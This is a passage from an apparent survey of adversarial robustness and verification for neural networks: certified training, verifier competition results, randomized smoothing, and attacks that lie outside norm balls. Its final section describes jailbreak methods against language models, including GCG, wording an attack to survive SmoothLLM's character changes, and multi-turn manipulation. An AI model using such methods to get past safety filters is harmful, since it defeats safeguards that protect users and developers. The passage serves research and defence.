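Training against interval bounds also penalizes networks that are robust but hard to bound. Suppose the first example's margin were $1.5 - w\,(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$. The model is robust for any $w$ below 1.5, but the interval bound is positive only for $w$ below 0.75. Training would push $w$ into the lower range even if a larger value fitted the data better. Recent methods therefore mix the interval loss with the loss on PGD examples and leave the rest of the verification to branch and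 bound.

On MNIST, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can nearly match. Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison includes a network with certified training that has 93.32% certified accuracy and 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images have neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives current figures for colour images. They cover six networks that one of the organizers trained with a mixed loss. α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. If the verifier settled every case that did not reach the time limit, adding the timeouts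 to the certified accuracy gives the highest possible true robust accuracy, shown in the last column.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Network | No attack | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
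| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but its true robust accuracy may be higher. A ranking by certified accuracy partly measures how easy the networks are to verify and how long the verifier ran.

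At 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 models in Scionis and colleagues' comparison kept 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.49% certified here. The gap mostly reflects the accuracy lost to certified training. It doesn't measure how much AutoAttack missed, because the two figures come from different networks. The certified network classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, which is less than the adversarially trained models achieve under attack. A buyer has to choose between a high figure that a better attack could lower and a much lower one that is guaranteed against every attack within the 8/255 limit.

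### The annual competition

The verification competition VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks and properties, with a time limit for each pair. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150 points, so guessing is rarely worthwhile. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

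In 2026, the regular part had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT was third with 2,679.

Ladner and colleagues also tested SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. A simple attack is enough for most problems that have a counterexample, but most proofs need branch and bound.

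Comparing the two tools also shows how often PGD misses a counterexample. On the eight benchmarks in the table, α,β-CROWN settled every problem, so we know exactly how many have a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Problems with a counterexample | Found by SuperSimple's PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 662 | 662 |
| Malware classifiers | 29 | 29 |
| Networks rewritten to be harder to verify | 24 | 24 |
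| Digits under realistic distortions | 8 | 8 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 6 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1 | 1 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 47 | 38 |
| Logic formulas written as networks | 50 | 34 |

On the first six benchmarks, PGD found all 730 adversarial inputs. It missed nine for the collision-avoidance networks, whose properties cover wide ranges of flight situations instead of small balls around one input. The logic formulas are 3-SAT problems, converted into networks much as in the proof of NP-completeness. They have up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all 100 problems, including the 50 whose formulas cannot be satisfied.

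PGD did worst on SoundnessBench, which was designed to hide errors from it. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. Together, these results suggest that PGD is fairly reliable on ordinary trained networks of modest size, but very unreliable when someone had a reason to hide the errors. However, the results come from problems that verifiers can settle, and PGD may do worse on problems that verifiers can't settle.

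Verifiers have become much faster. The original checks of the collision-avoidance networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within 116 seconds per check. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But those properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image, so they don't amount to a certified accuracy for ImageNet.

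How hard a network is to verify depends less on its number of parameters than on its types of layer and how many of its units could be either active or inactive under the perturbation. Two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each were harder to verify than VGG-16. α,β-CROWN was given 200 CIFAR-10 images for which PGD with 1,000 restarts had found no adversarial example on these transformers at a budget of only 1/255. It proved 123 robust within 100 seconds each and left the other 77 undecided.

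### Randomized smoothing

Large networks are difficult to verify because a verifier has to analyze every layer. Randomized smoothing avoids this by changing the model. Like Goldwasser and colleagues' defence against backdoors, it runs the original network, called the base model, on many copies of the input, each with added normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. It then returns the class the base model predicts most often.

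Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 how far this majority answer can be trusted. Let $\underline{p_A}$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class and $\overline{p_B}$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. In the form that Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, give, the smoothed model's answer is constant within the L2 radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\right),$$

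where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$.

For two classes, this simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$, and the reason is geometric. Suppose the base model answers A for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who shifts the input by $\delta$ gains most if the region for A ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. The share for A then falls to

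$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other region of the same probability loses more. The share stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The simpler bound in the section on backdoors would give only about 0.61.

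Random sampling can certify the smoothed model because its answer depends on a probability, which a sample can estimate. Sampling cannot prove an ordinary network robust, and the base model may still have adversarial examples arbitrarily close to the input. The certificate covers only the majority vote, so it does not apply if the developer later saves time by running the base model once without noise.

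The estimate can also be wrong. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, $p_A$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the radius is about 2.5σ. At that confidence level, each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of overstating the radius, so a test on 10,000 images could produce about ten overstated certificates. Cullen and colleagues allow a 0.5% chance of error per certificate, which could produce about fifty.

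Smoothing works on full-size ImageNet models. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, and in 2023 a group led by Carlini raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. These figures can't be compared with the 53.9% accuracy that the best ImageNet model in Scionis and colleagues' study kept under AutoAttack, because that test used an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Within that budget, an image with 150,528 values can move an L2 distance of up to 6.1. If every value changes by the same amount, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of only a third of one colour level per value.

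Attacks on smoothed models test how far the nearest error lies beyond the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues designed an attack that uses the certificates. Each step jumps beyond the certified ball around the current point, since that ball cannot contain an error. Once the attack finds an error, it uses the certificate around the misclassified point to move back towards the original image without leaving the wrong class. The median size of its successful perturbations was more than 10% smaller than for earlier attacks. The researchers conclude that developers should keep certificates secret, which may slow an attacker down. The attack doesn't invalidate any certificate, because all its errors lie outside the original image's certified radius.

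A certificate shows that a model's answer is constant around an input. It is often misread as showing that the answer is correct, but adversarial examples can have certificates too. Testers can check the answer against the label, but no label is available when the model is in use.

### What a certificate can still get wrong

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. Take the margin

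$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10^8) - 10^8 - 0.5$$

for $x$ between 1 and 3. In exact arithmetic it is $x - 0.5$, which is at least 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around $10^8$ are 8 apart, so adding $x$ changes nothing and the computer returns −0.5. The proof is correct and the running model is wrong on every input. If the computer first adds $10^8$ and 0.5 and then subtracts the result, it returns 0, so even the order of operations matters. Trained networks rarely contain such numbers, and rounding usually matters only when the margin is close to zero. But someone who wants a misleading certificate can put them there. A few tools, including PyRAT when it runs on a CPU, take rounding into account in their bounds.

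Rounding also affects how the competition judges counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another had its counterexample accepted. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it keeps its points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that claimed a proof.

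Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect, a category that includes missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 such answers, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer blamed on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because the competition can reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the two vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. These proofs may be correct, but a false one would be unlikely to be detected, because the benchmark's creators had already removed most images for which PGD could find an adversarial example. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.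 SobolBox, which estimates output ranges by sampling and optimization, earned points for 204 claimed proofs, although its developer describes such answers as unsound.

A better safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small independent program can check every step. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers do this, accepting a proof usually means trusting the verifier itself, which is a large program.

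The verified model may also differ from the one in use. To make verification feasible, the transformer benchmark uses a network with fewer layers and a different kind of normalization. An object-detection benchmark replaces most of the network with a much smaller one. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a proof about the simplified network does not carry over to the original. Nor does a proof carry over if developers compress the network's weights or change how they resize images after the check.

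Certified accuracy describes only the inputs checked. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva prove that no classifier with continuous inputs and at least two possible answers is robust around every input, no matter how small the ball, because some inputs lie right next to a decision boundary. In their example, a linear model classifies all five training points correctly but changes its answer at about 0.695, close to the training point at 0.7. They infer that checking selected inputs can never settle whether a model is robust. That follows if "robust" means robust everywhere, which no useful classifier can be. Certified accuracy on a random test set still gives a fair estimate for new inputs from the same source, and when a single decision matters, the user can run the verifier on that input.

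## Attacks that lie outside the ball

A proof of robustness covers only the changes its threat model allows. A certificate for the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 does not cover an image that differs from the original by more than 8/255 in even one pixel value, however similar the two look to a person.

### A picture moved by one pixel

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image shows a plain light square, 16 pixels wide, on a dark background, with colour values of 200 inside the square and 50 outside it. Moving the square one pixel to the right darkens a column of 16 pixels on its left and lightens a column of 16 on its right. With three colour values per pixel, 96 of the image's 3,072 values change by 150 each, while the usual budget allows each value to change by at most 8.

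The L2 distance between the two pictures is √96 × 150/255, or about 5.8, and the L1 distance is about 56. A one-pixel shift might change a smooth sky by less than 8 everywhere, but in a fine texture such as grass it can exceed the budget at most pixels. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the same example in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* to argue that these distances are poor measures of what people notice.

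Other everyday changes also take a picture outside the ball. Brightening it by 10% raises a value of 200 to 220. A colour function, which replaces each colour with another throughout the picture, can change every value by that much. A sticker of 5 × 5 pixels affects at most 75 values but can change each from one end of the range to the other.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that rotations and shifts fool image classifiers, and that gradient methods do not reliably find the worst ones. But a rotation and a shift involve only three numbers, so an evaluator can try every combination on a grid. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. With 31 angles at each position, there are 1,519 images to check, compared with up to $10^{3780}$ in the ball.

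### Training for one change and testing on another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture against different attacks, with budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1. The last column gives the share of 1,000 test images on which every L-infinity and L1 attack failed.

| Trained on | No attack | L-infinity | L1 | Both |
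|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity attacks | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 attacks | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Tramèr and Boneh rotated the images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. The L-infinity network's accuracy fell to about 9%, little more than the ordinary network's 5.9%. An MNIST network with L-infinity training fell to 0.2% accuracy.

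The MNIST results also help explain why PGD overestimated L2 robustness so badly on the Mądry group's "secret" network. Tramèr and Boneh found that its first layer relies on units such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.34\,(x-0.3))$, which output zero for any pixel value below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3 can't activate these units there, and the network resists it. An L2 attack with a budget of 2 can activate some of them by turning four black pixels completely white. But the gradient through these units is zero at a black pixel, so it gives PGD no information about which four pixels to change.

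Their own L-infinity network had the same weakness. Its accuracy was 78.1% under L2 PGD but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels. The network achieved the L-infinity robustness it was trained for, but it was not trained for L2 robustness.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tried a wider range of attacks on 48 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Some attacks make L-infinity, L2 or L1 changes, while others warp the image, alter its compressed JPEG form, or cover it with fog, snow or a wavy pattern called Gabor noise. Each attack uses gradients to search for a version that fools the network, for example by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

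Some attacks are stronger than others, so Kang and colleagues score a model $M$ against attack $A$ relative to models trained for that attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

The numerator adds up the model's accuracy at six attack strengths. The denominator adds up the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieved at each strength. A score of 50 therefore means the model has half the accuracy that training against $A$ would give. The last column averages the scores for L1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, none of which these networks were trained on.

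| Training | No attack | L-infinity score | Average on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, $\epsilon$ = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, $\epsilon$ = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, $\epsilon$ = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, $\epsilon$ = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity, 8, and L2, 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training carries over to other attacks to some extent, since every adversarially trained network beats the ordinary one. But increasing the training budget from 4 to 16 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) raised the L-infinity score by 17 points and lowered the average score on the other attacks by almost 5, a loss that a leaderboard testing only L-infinity would miss.

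AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised another network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without using adversarial examples or losing clean accuracy. That is still less than half of what L2 training achieved. The suite contains only a sample of possible attacks, and those attacks are no longer unforeseen once developers train on them, so Kang and colleagues advise against training on the suite.

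### Training on several changes at once

Tramèr and Boneh ran each attack on every training image and trained on whichever result had the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, this gave 61.1% accuracy against L-infinity and L1 attacks together. Networks trained against only one type reached 71.0% for L-infinity and 66.2% for L1, so a single network could have reached 66.2% on both if the two aims did not conflict. On MNIST, separate networks reached 91.1% for L-infinity, 78.5% for L1 and 71.8% for L2, but the network trained on all three reached only 52.4% against them together. It had learned the same thresholds that ignore dark pixels, which masked its gradients during training. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

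Some of the conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is for an artificial task with two equally likely labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals $y$, and $d$ weak ones, which are normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1. With $d = 3072$ and $\eta = 0.036$, the sum of the weak features has the correct sign 97.7% of the time, so either the strong feature or the weak ones together would make a good classifier.

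An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.072$ can shift all the weak features to indicate the opposite label. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature. If the first attacker alters an input with label 1 and the second alters one with label −1, both results have a strong feature that indicates 1 and weak features that indicate −1. The two altered inputs have the same distribution, so a classifier can't tell which label is correct, and its accuracies against the two attacks add up to at most 100%. The trade-off is less severe on real images, where the CIFAR-10 network's accuracies of 65.7% and 62.5% add up to more than 100%.

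Among distance measures, training on two can also protect against a third. If a linear model with clean margin $m$ and weights $w$ is robust to L1 changes of size $\epsilon_1$ and L-infinity changes of size $\epsilon_\infty$, then $m > \epsilon_1\max_i|w_i|$ and $m > \epsilon_\infty\sum_i|w_i|$. Multiplying the two gives

$$m^2 > \epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty\,\max_i|w_i|\,\sum_i|w_i| \;\geq\; \epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty\,\|w\|_2^2,$$

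so the model is also robust to L2 changes of size $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. For budgets of 12 and 8/255, this is 0.61. With 3,072 inputs, the L1 ball alone would guarantee only 0.22 and the L-infinity ball 0.03. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) recounts that Croce and Hein derived certificates for all such norms from certificates for L1 and L-infinity. They later made networks robust to several norms by fine-tuning them on those two attacks alone.

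Researchers are still improving these methods. *S2O* (2026) claims the best accuracy yet on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack may use any of the three norms. Its larger set of budgets is 8/255 for L-infinity, 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The square that moved by one pixel is outside all three balls, at distances of 150/255, 5.8 and 56.

Changes that no norm describes well are harder to combine with norm-bounded attacks in training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and measures how training on one affects robustness to another. When a CIFAR-10 network was already L-infinity-robust, a few rounds of training on norm-bounded attacks improved its robustness to most "semantic" attacks, such as natural-looking corruptions. Training on most semantic attacks, however, reduced robustness to the norm-bounded ones.

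An attacker can also mix several kinds of change in one image. Against a linear model, splitting the budget between two norms does not help. If the full budget would lower the margin by $D_1$ under one norm and $D_2$ under the other, using a fraction $\beta$ on the first and the rest on the second lowers it by $\beta D_1 + (1-\beta)D_2$, which is never more than the larger of the two. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining a partial rotation or shift with weaker L-infinity noise had a larger effect. In networks trained on both kinds of change separately, it lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

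### A ball that is too large

Enlarging the ball to contain all these attacks does not work, because the larger ball will also contain images that people would put in a different class. A model that gives the same answer throughout such a ball is wrong about those images but counts as right under a certificate. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance and look for it in MNIST models.

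The automated search takes a digit, finds the training image of another class that is most similar to it after small rotations and shifts, and moves the digit towards that image as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of these labellers agreed on a new label.

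| L-infinity budget | Automated alterations that succeeded | Hand-made alterations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Even the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore too large for some digits. At a budget of 0.4, a network by Zhang and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 87%. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered images, but its predictions matched the human labels for only 63% of them. For the hand-made images, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but its assumption that the true label stays the same throughout the ball is false.

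Robust training made this problem worse. On automatically altered images whose label had changed at a perturbation limit of 0.4, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, compared with 16% for an L-infinity adversarially trained one. These percentages come from only a few dozen images, but Tramèr and colleagues also found that models agreed with people less as the perturbation budget used in training increased. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

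A distance that solved both problems would have to place every image of the same class closer to the original than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because with it and one labelled example of each class, we could classify any new image perfectly by choosing the nearest example.

For colour photographs, current budgets seem much safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L-infinity changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A model whose prediction is constant within that distance would still label the pineapple a goldfinch. The certified radius of 0.5 from randomized smoothing is far smaller.

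### Whether attackers stay inside the ball

Researchers chose small balls partly because they make evaluation easy. A small enough change keeps an image's original label, so nobody has to label the altered images. Teams can also compare their results directly. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the ball as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to other problems. Failure on this problem is also informative, because a model that errs on faint noise will also err against any attacker who can add that noise and make other changes.

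Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues object to presenting such results as security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Spammers and malware authors write their inputs from scratch. An attacker can make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by knocking the sign over.

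They also attacked the Mądry group's MNIST network with conspicuous changes that leave the digit readable. Changing only background pixels, at least a few pixels away from the digit, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries and without access to the weights. A ball large enough to contain the background changes would also contain images of other digits, so a larger budget could not provide a defence.

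If an attacker may submit any image, the simplest attack is to try unaltered images until the model misclassifies one. Tramèr and Boneh's undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 4.3% of unaltered images, so this takes about 23 tries on average. Their L-infinity network misclassifies 8%, so it takes 12 or 13. The certified network from the 2026 verification competition misclassifies 43%, so it takes two or three.

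Whether robust training is worthwhile then depends on how common attacks are and on their type. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from L-infinity attackers, the undefended network errs on $4.3(1-q) + 100q$ percent of all inputs and the robust one on $8(1-q) + 29q$ percent. The robust network is better once $q$ exceeds about 5%. If the attackers use L1 changes instead, the robust network errs on 83.6% of their inputs, and the break-even point rises to about 18%.

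In a passage under his own name, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much ordinary test errors matter for security. A rare error that an attacker can easily find and repeat may be worse than many scattered ones. He also defends work on small changes as basic research. The two positions are compatible as long as a paper doesn't present accuracy within a ball as protection for a deployed system. Gilmer and colleagues' evidence against the original hope is stronger, because the best methods for small balls had mostly optimized accuracy within the ball and had not carried over to other attacks.

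### Go programs and newly trained opponents

In the board game Go, an attacker can make any legal move, and there is no natural way to measure whether a change is small or large. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which is a threat people easily learn to recognize.

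*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to resist it. For the third, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

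The first two defences worked well against the adversaries used in training. In the nine-round experiment, the program learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries, which could query the defended network but not read its weights. The third column shows how much the program searched before each move.

| Defended program | New adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
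|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

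KataGo plays at a superhuman level with only 64 search steps. The separately trained adversary that beat it used less than 5% as much computation as KataGo's training. More search helped against some adversaries, reducing one adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, but other ring attacks still worked at 65,536 steps.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring that differed in ways that hardly matter to a person. The programs had learned to handle the rings they saw in training without learning the general pattern. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many variations the nine rounds could cover. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, since learning to resist any fixed attack took little computation. These results describe programs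 from 2024 and earlier.

### Text has no agreed ball

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. PGD cannot take small steps between tokens, because no text corresponds to a point between them. The GCG attack, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradients to shortlist promising token replacements and then runs the model to find which works best.

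Defining which replacements the attacker may make is harder. Changing one letter turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe", while "doctors no longer consider this medicine dangerous" shares almost no words with the original but means nearly the same. A ball based on the number of edits therefore includes sentences with a different meaning and excludes paraphrases. A distance that always ranked texts by meaning would have the same problem as one that ranked images by class. Many tasks also lack a single correct answer, so an evaluator needs a rule for deciding when an attack has succeeded.

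Much recent work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated twelve published defences for language models and defeated most of them, although the original papers had reported few successful attacks.

Certificates for text exist, but each needs its own definition of a permitted change. *CluCERT* (2025), which adapts randomized smoothing to language models, cites earlier certificates for word substitutions and for a limited number of edits. Of the two, word substitution is closer to people's idea of unchanged meaning. With five approved synonyms for each word, a 20-word sentence has $6^{20}$, or about $4\times10^{15}$, versions. A proof can cover all of them, but not a version that changes the word order or uses an unlisted synonym.

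Another certificate covers text that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. The system deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $d$, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the attacker added at most $d$ tokens, one of these prompts is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the request alone. This takes $d+1$ checks, but if the attacker can insert up to ten tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, there are about $2\times10^{13}$ versions to check. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request.

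SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. The certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. Under this assumption, if enough characters change in 80% of copies, a majority vote over 11 copies defeats the attack at least 98.8% of the time.

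*Towards Realistic Guarantees* weakens this assumption by allowing an attack to survive $k$ changes with some probability. If that probability is 20%, the changes defeat the attack in only 64% of copies, and the guarantee for the majority falls to about 83%. Both certificates depend on an assumption about the attack, whereas randomized smoothing for images covers every change within its radius. An attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to write the attack as an argument in plain English, which may survive many misspellings.

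*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina et al., 2026) certifies models against random changes to a prompt instead. It fine-tunes the model to correct a systematic shift that these changes cause in its components' outputs. This helps ordinary users, whose wording varies without intent to mislead. But attackers don't choose words at random, so the certificate doesn't cover their prompts.

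A certificate for a single prompt also does not cover a conversation in which the attacker works towards the goal over several messages. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* treats this as a separate threat and cites work in which psychological manipulation across several turns raised attack success rates by up to 32 percentage points.
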